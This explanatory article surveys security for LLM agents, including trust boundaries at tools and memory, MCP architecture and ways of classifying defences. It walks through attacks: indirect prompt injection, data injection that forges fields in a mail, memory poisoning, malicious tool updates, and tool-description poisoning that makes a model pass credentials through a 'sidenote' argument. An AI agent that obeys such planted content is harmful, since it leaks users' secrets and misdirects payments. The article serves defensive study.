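# Defences for LLM agents: local, collaborative and server-side measures and the trust boundaries at tools and memory

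## How an LLM agent works and who can attack it

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. Coding assistants, browsing agents and office assistants all work this way. They read text from strangers and can also spend money, send mail or run commands, so a hostile sentence in a web page may cause a wrong payment, where a plain chatbot would only have given a wrong answer. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 247 papers, treats agent security as a problem of whole software systems acting with someone else's authority, not just of what a model can be tricked into writing.

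Defences for agents differ in what they do and where they run. Some run on the user's machine, some on the servers of the company that supplies the model or a tool, and some split the work between device and cloud or among several agents. Whether a defence can stop a given attack depends on which parties exchange information and what they send each other.

### One turn of the loop

The agent runtime is ordinary software that builds the model's prompts, executes its tool calls and stores the agent's memory. The deployer is whoever runs this software. The model provider is the company whose servers run the language model.

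A small firm might run an assistant on its own computer and rent the model from a provider. The bookkeeper asks the assistant to read a supplier's emailed invoice, pay it if it matches the order, and remember the bank details. The assistant has tools for email, the order database and payments.

The runtime starts by assembling a prompt from the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools), the bookkeeper's request, anything relevant from memory (a store that persists after the task ends) and the results of earlier tool calls. It sends this text to the provider, and the model returns more text, which may be a final answer or a tool call. A tool call names a tool and fills in its arguments, for example to fetch mail from a particular sender. The call has no effect until the runtime parses the reply, checks it against any permissions the deployer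 has set, and runs the tool. The mail tool then fetches the message, and the runtime appends the result to the growing text. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this text the agent context. A turn may also end with a write to memory.

The invoice job takes about five such turns: fetch the mail, look up the order, pay, save the bank details and report back. Tool orchestration means choosing the tools, filling in their arguments, executing the calls and passing the results along. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate retrieval tools, which only collect information, from execution tools, which change something. In this job, the payment is the call that is hard to reverse. Because the runtime keeps appending results to the context, it sends the invoice to the provider in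 four of the five requests, unless it trims the invoice.

### The parts of an MCP deployment

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling tools on separate servers. *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) divides a deployment into a host, clients and servers.

The host is the application the user works with. In the example it is the agent runtime, and the deployer runs it. It holds the full conversation, handles the user's consent and controls which connections exist. The host contains one client per server, which passes messages between the two. The deployer runs the clients too, though their code may come from a ready-made development kit. A server offers the tools. A tool supplier writes it, and it can run as a remote service or as a process on the user's own machine. A local server is easy to misjudge because it runs on the deployer's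 computer but somebody else wrote its code.

Under the Model Context Protocol's design rules, servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The payment server should receive only a payee, an account number and an amount, not any mail. In practice, it receives whatever the model puts in the arguments.

A Model Context Protocol working group runs the official registry, a catalogue of servers that is still in preview and is backed by Anthropic, GitHub, PulseMCP and Microsoft. The registry holds only metadata, which covers a server's name, where to find it and how to start it. The code is hosted elsewhere, for instance on the package site npm. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the registry checks that a publisher owns the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, and leaves code scanning to package sites and to the marketplaces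 that reuse its listings. A listing is therefore decent evidence of who published a server, but almost no evidence that the server is safe.

The model provider is outside this arrangement, since the host calls the model separately. In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) add the provider, the network transport and the registry to the host, client and server, making six layers with separate owners. They argue that a defence that works in one layer may be impossible to enforce from another.

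### The boundaries the invoice crosses

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests need checking because they pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine. At each boundary, they asked what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands between the two.

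| Crossing | What passes | What a check would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Sender to mailbox | The invoice, as anyone might have written it | Does it really come from the supplier? |
| Mail server to runtime | Sender, subject and body in one tool result | Which parts does the mail service vouch for, and which did the sender write? |
| Runtime to model provider | Request, invoice, order and memory in one prompt | Does the provider need the private values? |
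| Model provider to runtime | Proposed tool calls, with values copied from the invoice | Does this call serve the bookkeeper's request? |
| Runtime to order server, and back | An order number from the invoice; the order record | Is this the right order, and is the record genuine? |
| Runtime to payment server | Payee, account number, amount | Does the account belong to the supplier? |
| Runtime to memory | The bank details | Should later tasks rely on them? |
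| Memory to a later prompt | The same details, perhaps without the mail they came from | Where did they come from? |

The same account number can pass unchanged from the mailbox to the payment, and the software cannot determine from the digits whether an honest supplier typed them. The number may cross the last trust boundary months later, which makes memory poisoning (getting false or malicious content into an agent's memory so that it affects later tasks) attractive to an attacker.

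A missed check can cause serious harm. Zhang and colleagues point out that every stage of a local runtime has the full privileges of the user who launched it, so no internal boundary contains a fault in one component. They also describe misplaced checks, such as a permission gate that runs only after the action it should have stopped.

### Why the model cannot do the checking

Labelling the mail as data and telling the model never to obey it helps, but is not a reliable defence. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. Databases once had a similar flaw, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers fixed it with queries that keep the command and the typed text apart, so that the database can never execute the text. A language model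 has no such separation. It receives one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next token, whether the earlier ones came from the deployer or a stranger.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page or a tool result, and the model follows them. David C gives the example of a CV with hidden text instructing a recruiter's system to approve the candidate. Delimiters, role labels and written warnings make the attack harder, but, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts it, "they do not create a hard security boundary."

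Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined the internal activity of several open models to find out why prompt injection works. They wrapped identical text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers to identify the label from that activity. When text carried a tool label but sounded like a user, the classifiers mostly identified it as user text. Style outweighed the label, and attacks worked more often when this effect was stronger. It is still unclear whether this holds for the largest models.

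Plain planted commands do often fail now. Choi and colleagues measured success rates of 0.0% to 0.7% for them against the best agent defences. But the same authors found another way in, one that involves no command at all. Write $I$ for the instructions, $D_T$ for trusted data such as the sender field the mail service fills in, $D_U$ for untrusted data such as the body of a mail, and $D_A$ for the attacker's text, which always arrives inside $D_U$. A planted instruction succeeds when the model responds as if the attacker's text were part of the instructions:

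$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx LLM(I \Vert D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

In what they call agent data injection, the model responds as if that text were trusted data:

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx LLM(I, (D_T \Vert D_A, D_U))$$

The attacker injects false data by imitating punctuation. Mail tools return messages in a fixed format, with brackets, colons and quotation marks separating the fields. An attacker who types similar marks into the body of one mail can make it look like two, with the second apparently from somebody else. The trick doesn't work on an ordinary parser, but it often works on language models, even when the tool has altered the marks to neutralise them. Across six models, it worked 31.3% to 43.3% of the time on JSON, a common data format. Data injection still succeeded in up to 50.0% of attempts against defences that had stopped nearly all planted instructions.

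The invoice task is highly vulnerable to this. An attacker only needs an email that appears to contain a note from the supplier's address giving a new account number. A filter that looks for planted instructions won't catch the email, because it contains none. The bookkeeper has already ordered the payment and the amount matches the order, so the assistant makes the payment as asked and the money goes to the wrong account.

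### Three threats

The attacker in that story is an outsider who plants content. In Choi and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can send an email or post a comment but cannot alter the agent, its system prompt or the user's request, and none of the tools are malicious. Kim and colleagues consider this attacker the most constrained type and highly realistic.

A malicious or compromised tool supplier has more means of attack, because the supplier's own code runs whenever the agent calls the tool. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) studies an attacker who controls a single tool's release channel. An update adds harmful code to a benign tool but leaves its name, description, input format and normal function unchanged. An altered payment tool, for example, could pay an invoice correctly and make a second transfer in the same call. The model processes no suspicious text, so hardening it against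 injection does not stop this attack. Suppliers can also attack through the model with malicious tool descriptions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, adds that attacks can arrive through software dependencies, installers and the add-on packages called skills.

The model provider poses a different problem because it receives the invoice, the order and the bank details even when everything works as intended. Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, assume an "honest-but-curious" provider, which runs the model correctly but may retain what it receives. *Ask Without Telling* (2026) adds that such a provider may analyse the complete transcript to infer what the user is really trying to do. Users often do not know what they are sending. In one case Xia and Park describe, a routine command for listing running programs printed a secret access key, which stayed in the transcript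 for every later turn. Stored memories leak the same way, as *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* (2026) notes, so processing next month's invoice would send the saved bank details to the provider again.

The outsider and the tool supplier chiefly threaten integrity, which for Kim and colleagues means that data and actions stay trustworthy and free of unauthorised changes. The curious provider threatens confidentiality, which means that only authorised parties get the information. But attackers can use planted instructions to steal data as well. In the EchoLeak case, which Kim and colleagues recount, a malicious document embedded in a company email led an agent to send private data to an attacker's server without anyone clicking anything. Tool suppliers can also be merely curious. *ToolMinimize* (2026) considers operators who follow the rules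 but log and resell the arguments they receive.

Researchers usually study one threat and assume the others are absent. Choi and colleagues assume the tools are honest, Xia and Park trust both the tools and the local runtime, and *ToolMinimize* excludes prompt injection and malicious providers. A good result against a curious provider is therefore not evidence that a defence works against a forged invoice.

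### Attack success rate and utility

Most tests of defences report the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes with the defence switched on.

Suppose testers give the invoice assistant 200 hostile mails and 100 honest jobs. With no defence, 60 of the mails divert a payment, an attack success rate of 30%, and the assistant completes 80 of the jobs. With a defence, 6 mails succeed and the assistant completes 72 jobs, so the attack success rate falls to 3% and utility falls from 80% to 72%.

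Either number alone can mislead. An assistant that refuses every payment has a 0% attack success rate but is useless, and *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) makes the same point about a privacy defence that blocks all output. A defence can improve both security and utility. *ATrust* (2026) describes one that starts by trusting only the user's request and gradually admits outside information that the task needs. On AgentDyn, a set of test tasks and attacks for agents, it cut the attack success rate from 37.80% to 4.37% and raised utility by 10.00%, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model.

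A low success rate per attempt can still leave a substantial overall risk, because an attacker can easily send many emails. If each hostile invoice has an independent 3% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends 23 of them has slightly better than even odds that at least one succeeds ($1 - 0.97^{23} \approx 0.50$). This assumes the attacker keeps sending the kind of email the testers tried. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, may have a much higher chance per email.

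## How surveys classify agent defences

Surveys of agent security classify the same defences differently because they address different questions. An engineer building the invoice assistant needs to know which component to change. The firm that paid the forged invoice wants to know who was responsible for stopping the payment, which a list of techniques doesn't show.

### Sorting by how a defence works

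*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) has the coarsest scheme, separating prevention (preprocessing the input or changing the model) from detection (flagging malicious inputs or outputs). *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses six categories: input filtering, architectural modification, runtime control, training-time mitigation, governance and multi-agent defence. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) make the finest division by mechanism in *A Survey on Agentic Security*. They distinguish ten defence strategies and compare them on scalability, robustness to attackers, overhead and coverage.

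Sorting defences this way makes similar ones easy to compare, since researchers can run the same test on two input filters. But the categories tend to overlap. In the six-part scheme, "training-time mitigation" refers to when a defence acts and "multi-agent defence" to how many agents take part, so a filter that several agents run together fits two headings. The review files each study under its main mechanism.

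Rostamzadeh and colleagues let a defence belong to several categories. They sort MCP defences by layer and also into four types: static checks before execution, monitoring at run time, isolation, and decision-level defences, which analyse how the model picks a tool and fills in its arguments. MCP-Guard, a proxy, belongs to the first three types. It scans traffic for known attack patterns, runs a trained detector for subtler ones, and uses a language model to decide doubtful cases.

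A more serious drawback of classifying defences by mechanism is that it leaves out who can deploy them. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for models sold as cloud services, puts Llama Guard and Constitutional Classifiers in the same group. Both are trained classifiers that check text going into and out of a model. A developer can run Llama Guard in front of any commercial model, but only the provider can deploy Constitutional Classifiers, so the firm with the invoice assistant would have to ask its provider for them.

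### Sorting by threat, layer and time

*A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents* (2026) matches defences to three kinds of attack. External interaction attacks arrive through content and tools, internal cognitive attacks corrupt reasoning or memory, and multi-agent collaboration attacks exploit the messages agents send each other. The survey acknowledges that one attack can do all three, and classifies each by its first or dominant point of compromise. The forged invoice would count as external interaction because it arrives by mail. This classification is reasonable, but it draws attention away from what happens when the assistant later saves the attacker's bank details.

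Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, objects to any classification by attack type. An optimised change to a model's numerical inputs and a poisoned document in an agent's memory may both be labelled "adversarial inputs", but the first is remedied in the model and the second in memory management, so a designer can't tell from the label where to put a control.

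Chu's alternative is a grid. One axis has seven layers: Foundation (the model itself), Cognitive, Memory, Tool Execution, Multi-Agent Coordination, Ecosystem (which includes third-party tool servers and the supply chain) and Governance. The other has four time scales:

- Instantaneous attacks happen within one model call.
- Session-persistent attacks last for one session.
- Cross-session attacks build up through writes to memory.
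- "Sub-session-stack" attacks sit below any session, in the model's weights or training data. Chu also puts here harmful behaviour that has no distinct payload.

Chu places 15 classes of defence in the resulting 28 cells. The time axis is the most useful addition. A filter that examines each prompt separately may catch a malicious sentence that takes effect at once. But if fraudulent bank details are saved in June and used for a payment in September, the attack spans sessions, and the September prompt may contain nothing suspicious.

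Chu also offers a theorem that a control at one layer has zero power to detect an attack localised at another. Many attacks fall outside the theorem because they aren't confined to one layer. Poisoned mail, for example, passes through a tool before it reaches memory, so a check on the tool's output might catch it. The grid also rests on one person's judgement, since Chu coded all the papers alone and did not measure agreement with a second coder.

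*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses three broader layers and links each to the failures it is meant to contain. Interface defences filter incoming text and keep instructions apart from data, to prevent confusion between the two. Core defences protect memory and tool use, for example by tracking where a memory came from or giving each tool the fewest permissions it needs. They are meant to contain lasting contamination of memory and excessive authority. Runtime defences follow the whole task, cross-check its steps and correct or reverse them, to contain errors that grow over a long task or spread between agents.

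In this scheme, the "runtime layer" is a kind of monitoring during execution, which is different from the agent runtime. The core includes defences controlled by different parties, such as access rules for memory, which a deployer can write, and adversarial fine-tuning, which requires the ability to retrain the model.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers only prompt injection and sorts 41 defences by whether they intervene at the level of text, model or execution. If the supplier's mail contains a planted command, a text-level defence might delete the command, a model-level defence might train the model to ignore it, and an execution-level defence might refuse the payment it asks for. The levels differ in how far an attack has to get before the defence matters, and an execution-level check can still work after the attacker has fooled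 the model.

Shahriar and colleagues divide the same sequence into eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. They place memory, the tool interface and the channel between agents outside this loop because these persist from one cycle to the next. Defences can be classified more precisely with the eight stages than with Wang and colleagues' three levels, although a simple tool-calling agent may skip several stages.

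Privacy researchers sometimes organise their surveys around the data an agent touches, as *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) does. This approach suits a case like the saved bank details, because a defence that covers only the copy in memory leaves the copies in the email, the prompt and the tool call exposed.

### Sorting by who must act

Unlike these schemes, the one by Rostamzadeh and colleagues assigns responsibility. It uses six MCP layers and, for each of 49 attacks, names a primary defence layer, the earliest point at which somebody has both the authority and the information to prevent the attack. It also names a secondary layer, which limits the damage if the primary defence fails.

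Their worked example is a "rug pull", in which a supplier gets a harmless-looking tool approved and the harmful behaviour starts later. The registry can examine only what the supplier submits, such as the description and declared interface, so it approves the tool. The harmful behaviour appears when the tool runs, and the host is then the party in a position to contain it.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues base these assignments on ownership and architecture, and did not test whether a defence works better in its assigned layer. Some assignments are debatable. For example, they list memory poisoning under the model provider, but in the invoice case the deployer's runtime stores the memory, so the deployer is at least as well placed to check what goes into it.

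Zhou and colleagues group defences by "trust anchor", meaning the component on which the guarantee rests, and then record whether a customer can deploy each one without the provider's cooperation. They found that customers could deploy 20 of the 50 defences on their own. Customers can use this second test directly, because it separates the defences they can deploy now from those that need the provider's help.

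Responsibility can also fall on people who neither run nor supply the agent. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) studies agents that assemble profiles of private individuals from the web, and assigns defences to model vendors, the individuals themselves and publishers. A publisher can help, for instance, by stripping hidden metadata from photographs before posting them.

### Local, collaborative and server-side measures

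None of the surveys above sorts agent defences under the labels "local", "collaborative" and "server-side". These labels classify defences by who controls the software, not by where the computer is. Three works come close to this division.

The oldest survey, *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022), covers federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. It sorts defences by whether they run in the client, the server or the communication channel. Most run on the server, because the survey usually assumes that experts control the server, making it reliable, but can't control the clients. Someone worried that a model provider might look at their data starts from nearly the opposite assumption, because they distrust the server.

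*GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), which concerns agents that operate graphical interfaces, divides privacy protection into two categories, neither of them purely local. "Trustworthy remote service" covers approaches that rely on the provider's own privacy-preserving infrastructure. "Trustworthy local–remote hybrid service" covers approaches in which a local component works with a powerful but untrusted cloud model.

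Zhou and colleagues divide defences between customer and provider, which leaves the opposite gap, as they have no category for defences that involve both. They class CoGenesis and Hide-and-Seek as defences a customer can deploy alone, although both split a job between a model on the user's side and one in the cloud.

Four questions define the classes: who runs the control, what information reaches it, what it can block, and whom the user must trust.

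| Class | Who runs it | What information reaches it | What it can block | Whom the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | The user or deployer | Prompts, replies, tool calls and memory, but nothing inside the provider's or tool supplier's systems | Any request, tool call or memory write that passes through the runtime | The deployer, and whoever wrote the local software |
| Collaborative, device and cloud | The user's device and a cloud service, each doing part of the work | Everything on the device; in the cloud, only what the device releases | Release of data and local actions, on the device side | The device fully; the cloud to do its part |
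| Collaborative, among agents | Several agents, possibly with different operators | Each agent's own inputs, plus whatever the others share | Answers or actions the group rejects | Enough of the other agents to be honest and competent |
| Server-side | A model provider, tool server or registry | What customers or suppliers send to that server | That server's own replies, tool executions or listings | The operator of that server |

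In the invoice case, the deployer's runtime receives both the mail and the proposed payment, and can stop the payment. The model provider receives the same text and can train its model to be more cautious, but has no control over the payment server. The payment server can reject an unfamiliar account, but it never receives the mail, so it can't detect that the account number came from a forged note.

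The information available where a defence runs matters as much as the quality of its check. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) studies agents whose requests travel through a relay, which forwards traffic between the runtime and the model provider. The model replies normally, and a malicious relay alters the reply on its way back. On the Agent Security Bench tasks, ordinary prompt injection succeeded 42.6% of the time when it came in the user's prompt and 28.1% when it came in material the agent observed. The relay redirected the same models on 89.1% of tasks.

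The relay changed the reply after the provider's safeguards had run. The runtime's defences examined the altered reply, but they checked its content and had no evidence of who had written it. Improving either set of checks would not provide that evidence. If the provider signed each reply, the runtime could verify that nobody had changed it.

### Two meanings of "collaborative"

Researchers use "collaborative" to describe both work split between a device and the cloud and work shared among agents. The two have little in common from a security standpoint, so the word needs a qualifier each time.

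The device-cloud sense of collaboration is loose. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (2025) describes two roles for a small model on the user's device. As a "sensitive information gatekeeper", it removes private content from a request or discloses only what the task needs. As an "all-information guardian", it handles all sensitive data on the device and uses the cloud model for general knowledge. The survey counts both as collaboration because they involve two models.

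Defences can be classified by where the protective work happens. A defence is local if the device cleans a request and the cloud model then answers it like any other. It is collaborative if the protection comes from dividing the task so that the device and the cloud do different parts. *PAAC* (2026) is collaborative. It makes the on-device agent the judge and privacy guardian, and divides the two agents' roles at the privacy boundary. *PAAC* notes that earlier device-cloud agent systems split the work almost entirely because devices lack computing power, with privacy hardly considered, so a split between device and cloud does not by itself show that a system was designed as a defence.

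In "collaborative inference", the device and the server each run some of the layers of a single model, and the device sends its intermediate results instead of the prompt. Those results can still reveal the prompt. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that the original tokens remain identifiable through all the layers, so it adds small protective modules on the device.

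*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes a collaborative defence against an attacker who puts a series of questions to several agents, each holding part of a secret, and combines their answers. Each answer looks harmless, and no single agent could spot the pattern from its own conversation. In the paper's Collaborative Consensus Defense, the agents share their records of questions and answers, but not their private knowledge, and vote on whether to respond.

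*A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents* uses "collaboration" only for groups of agents. It classifies EcoAgent, which splits its work between a phone and the cloud, under defences against external interaction, so a reader looking up "collaborative defences" there would miss the device-cloud kind.

The trust involved also differs. With a device-cloud split, the user has to trust one known company. With several agents, the user may not know who operates them all and, as *ToolMinimize* points out, has consented only to the first agent's practices. But if a single deployer runs every agent on one computer, a vote among them adds no new party for the user to trust. Such a vote is a collaborative method that runs locally.

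### Hard cases

Company gateways are the most common difficulty in classifying defences. Lasso Security's MCP-Gateway, for example, is a proxy that sits between agents and tool servers and enforces access rules centrally. If the invoice firm runs such a gateway on its own network, the gateway is local to the firm, but the bookkeeper can't inspect it or turn it off and must trust the employer with whatever passes through it.

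Whether a defence is "local" depends on whose position it is judged from. This is usually the deployer's, because the deployer runs the agent and answers for the payment. For a question about what an employer learns from its staff's prompts, the right reference point is the employee, to whom the employer's gateway is remote. A gateway that another company hosts is remote to both. Zhou and colleagues call such operators intermediaries and treat them as separate parties who might read or alter traffic.

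Managed agents have almost no local part. *A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents* contrasts OpenClaw, whose code users can inspect, with Manus, which runs planning, reasoning and tool execution largely inside the provider's environment. Identical code for a permission check would be a local measure in OpenClaw but a server-side measure in Manus.

Conversely, a server-side defence can become local when a firm runs a model on its own servers. StruQ trains a model to ignore commands that appear in the data part of its input, so only the model's trainer can apply it. This makes it server-side for a customer of a commercial model, but a firm that holds the weights and can retrain them could apply it locally. Zhou and colleagues note more generally that a defence's trust assumptions depend on the form of deployment it presumes.

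Local software may also deserve less trust than its location suggests. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examines what happens to prompts when people run models on their own machines. The researchers tested how the software loads models, how long prompts stay in working memory, what the surrounding applications save, and whether clients of the same model are isolated from one another. The failures they found were not limited to working memory. Running a model locally removes the need to trust a cloud provider, but users must still trust the developers of the local software.

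A tool server running on the deployer's computer raises a similar problem. For example, a payment supplier's code might include a check for suspicious accounts. The deployer can stop the program, but the supplier can change the check in the next update. It makes more sense to treat the check as server-side, because its reliability depends on the supplier.

Some defences need action by both the user's side and the provider. With encrypted inference, the user's device encrypts the prompt and the provider's servers compute on it without reading it. Classified by where it runs, this defence is collaborative, but Zhou and colleagues found that no customer can adopt any such scheme alone, because the provider has to run the protocol. Signed replies are divided in the same way, with the provider signing and the runtime verifying. For a firm choosing defences, who can adopt a defence may matter more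 than where it runs. It is practical to list signed replies with server-side measures, because they have no effect until the provider starts signing.

### One defence under every scheme

Progent enforces detailed permission policies on an agent's tool calls. In the invoice assistant, such a policy might allow payments only to accounts already saved for known suppliers. The table shows where Progent falls under each scheme. Zhou and colleagues classify Progent themselves, and the other entries follow from the category definitions.

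| Scheme | Where Progent falls | What that leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Six mechanisms, in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* | Runtime control | Who can install it |
| Stage of the loop, from Shahriar and colleagues | Between action selection and execution | Who writes the policy |
| Layer and time, from Chu | Tool Execution, instantaneous | Which party owns that layer |
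| Interface, core or runtime, from Xu and colleagues | Core | That the check runs afresh at every call |
| Level of intervention, from Wang and colleagues | Execution | Whether the deployer or the tool supplier does the checking |
| Responsible party, from Rostamzadeh and colleagues | Host | How the check works |
| Trust anchor and deployability, from Zhou and colleagues | Architectural isolation; deployable by the customer | Whether it covers attacks that build up across sessions |
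| Place | Local | Which threat it addresses |

Xu and colleagues also list Progent among defences against tool misuse, while Zhou and colleagues list it among defences against attackers who plant content. Both classifications are right, because the attacker plants content that causes harm through the tool.

The omissions in the rows for Chu and for Zhou and colleagues matter most for the invoice. If the forged mail names a new account, the policy blocks the payment. If an earlier attack has already saved the attacker's account under the supplier's name, the payment satisfies the policy and goes through. Only the time axis distinguishes these cases and would lead a deployer to check for the second.

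Classifying defences by place also misses differences between them, as another local measure shows. *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* describes Trustworthy Virtual Memory, a system that replaces private values with placeholders before a prompt leaves the user's side and restores them just before a tool runs. Its design assumes trusted local software and an untrusted provider. The paper acknowledges that retrieved memories and tool results may contain hostile instructions, but its privacy measure covers only whether protected values reach the provider.

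Progent and Trustworthy Virtual Memory therefore share a class, although one restricts actions and the other hides data.

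## The trust boundary between an agent and its tools

Progent checks a tool call just before the tool runs. By then the supplier's description of the tool is already in the prompt, and the model has used it to choose the tool and fill in the arguments. After the tool runs, its result goes back into the prompt and influences the next call. The description, the call and the result each cross the trust boundary and need separate checks, because each crossing exposes different privileges to different untrusted data.

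### The crossings of one tool call

Before the bookkeeper types anything, the invoice assistant connects to the payment server, which returns a list of its tools with a name, a plain-language description and an input format for each. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* that most clients pass this text to the model without validating it. The server's supplier wrote the text, so it is untrusted, but it ends up in the same prompt as the deployer's instructions. A check has to determine whether the text only describes the tool or also contains instructions for the model.

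Next, the model picks a tool and writes the arguments. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output other software must validate before executing it. Here, the call uses the firm's authority to pay. A correctly formatted call can still pay the wrong person, because the model may have copied the account number from a forged invoice. A check therefore has to establish whether this call, with these values, serves the bookkeeper's request.

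When the runtime executes the call, the model's text becomes a file path, a shell command or a network request, and it runs with the runtime's permissions. The check at this point has to make sure, for example, that a file name doesn't contain a second command and that the operation stays within the folders and hosts the deployer intended. An attack can also happen before any tool is called. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes a flaw in mcp-remote, a widely used library for connecting to MCP servers, that let a malicious server run code on the user's machine when the client connected to it.

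The agent then adds the tool's result to the prompt. Dehghantanha puts tool outputs outside the trusted computing base, the set of components whose compromise would undermine the whole system's security. A legitimate tool can return hostile content written by someone else, as the mail tool does with a forged invoice, and a malicious tool can produce its own. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MCPXKIT*, describe a weather tool that returns an error message telling the model to verify its identity with another tool. A check on the result has to separate content the tool's operator can vouch for from content written by outsiders, and find any instructions in either.

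Finally, the result of one call shapes the next. In an example from *MCPThreatHive*, the output of a weather tool contains a malicious payload, which a file-writing tool, working as designed, then saves to disk. The check on the second call could catch this only if it tracked where the argument came from, which is the purpose of information-flow control.

Fang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested attacks through both tool descriptions and results in *We Should Identify and Mitigate Third-Party Safety Risks in MCP-Powered Agent Systems*. Every agent they built, on models that are now old, was vulnerable to at least one of six attack methods. The language models they used as detectors flagged all the plainly worded attacks but missed some disguised ones. They also had a model rewrite each tool's reply to keep only the useful information, which generally reduced successful attacks. This would probably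 not help with the forged invoice, because a new account number looks like useful information.

### Five boundaries inside a local runtime

Zhang and colleagues looked for these checks in OpenClaw's source code. They first diagrammed how data moves through the runtime and marked three main trust boundaries: where user input enters the agent's core, where the core hands work to tools and skills, and where the agent contacts the network.

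They applied STRIDE at each one. STRIDE is a standard list of six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They left out general denial of service, which usually shows up only in a running system, and repudiation, which concerns audit logs. They split tampering in two because the code that builds prompts is separate from the code that runs tools, and a guard on one does not protect the other. This produced five boundaries.

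| Boundary | What crosses it | Component that should check | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to prompt | Untrusted text on its way into a prompt or memory | Prompt builder, memory writer | Is it safe to put this among trusted instructions? |
| Value to execution | Values the model or user supplied | Tool dispatcher, skill loader | Is this value safe to execute or load? |
| Action to resource | File paths and sandbox settings | File and sandbox code | Does the action stay within its limits? |
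| Action to outside world | Web addresses, log lines, error messages | Network client, logger | Is it safe to send or record this? |
| Caller to function | The caller's identity | Permission gate | May this caller use this function? |

The audit covers faults in code, and Zhang and colleagues exclude failures that depend on the model's judgement. None of the five checks tests whether the bookkeeper wants to pay this account, so a runtime could pass them all and still pay the forged invoice.

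They collected 446 published security advisories for OpenClaw for which they could recover the vulnerable code, and most of the faults were familiar. The most common were authorisation bypass (77), path traversal (31), in which a file path leads outside its permitted folder, and command injection (30). Some were specific to agents. In one case, the runtime copied the working folder's name into the system prompt without cleaning it, so an attacker who controlled the name could insert instructions. These faults are in the code, so training the model to refuse suspicious requests does not fix them.

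Zhang and colleagues then wrote rules for two code-scanning programs, Semgrep and CodeQL. Many of the rules look for a risky operation with no matching guard nearby. They developed the rules on 229 advisories published before April 2026 and tested them on 217 later ones. The new rules raised Semgrep's detection rate from 21.7% to 66.8% and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%. The standard rules did badly because they were written for ordinary web applications. Across all the advisories, Semgrep's standard rules caught none of the 15 involving symbolic links (files that redirect to another location), while the extended set caught 13.

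These detection rates reflect lenient scoring, which credited a rule for flagging anything in a file that the eventual fix changed. On the current OpenClaw code, the two extended scanners raised 3,473 and 3,756 alerts. A reviewer examined 50 of them and found that only six, or 12%, matched the weakness the rule described. The rules are also poor at detecting flaws such as an incomplete list of blocked addresses, where the code looks correct and only an entry is missing. They can help an auditor decide where to look, but they produce too many false alarms to run unattended. Zhang and colleagues expect the five boundaries to apply to other local agents, but they tested only OpenClaw.

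### Malicious tool descriptions

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description or other metadata. *MCP-ITP* (2026) explains that these instructions enter the model's context when the client registers the tool. They are therefore present before the user's first request and can affect how the model handles it, even if the request has nothing to do with that tool.

Huang and colleagues tested a tool that adds two numbers but also takes a text argument called "sidenote". The tool's description contains instructions for the model to read two files of credentials, pass their contents as the sidenote, and distract the user by explaining the mathematics of addition. If the model complies, it sends the credentials to the tool in what looks like an ordinary addition. A payment tool could extract data from the invoice firm in the same way if its description called for the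 supplier's recent emails "for fraud screening".

Tool descriptions can influence which tool an agent chooses and what argument values it passes, as *MCP-38* (2026) notes. Attackers can also hide text in them with zero-width characters that human reviewers don't see. *MCPThreatHive* adds that the descriptions of individual parameters can carry instructions too, so reviewing only the main description is not enough.

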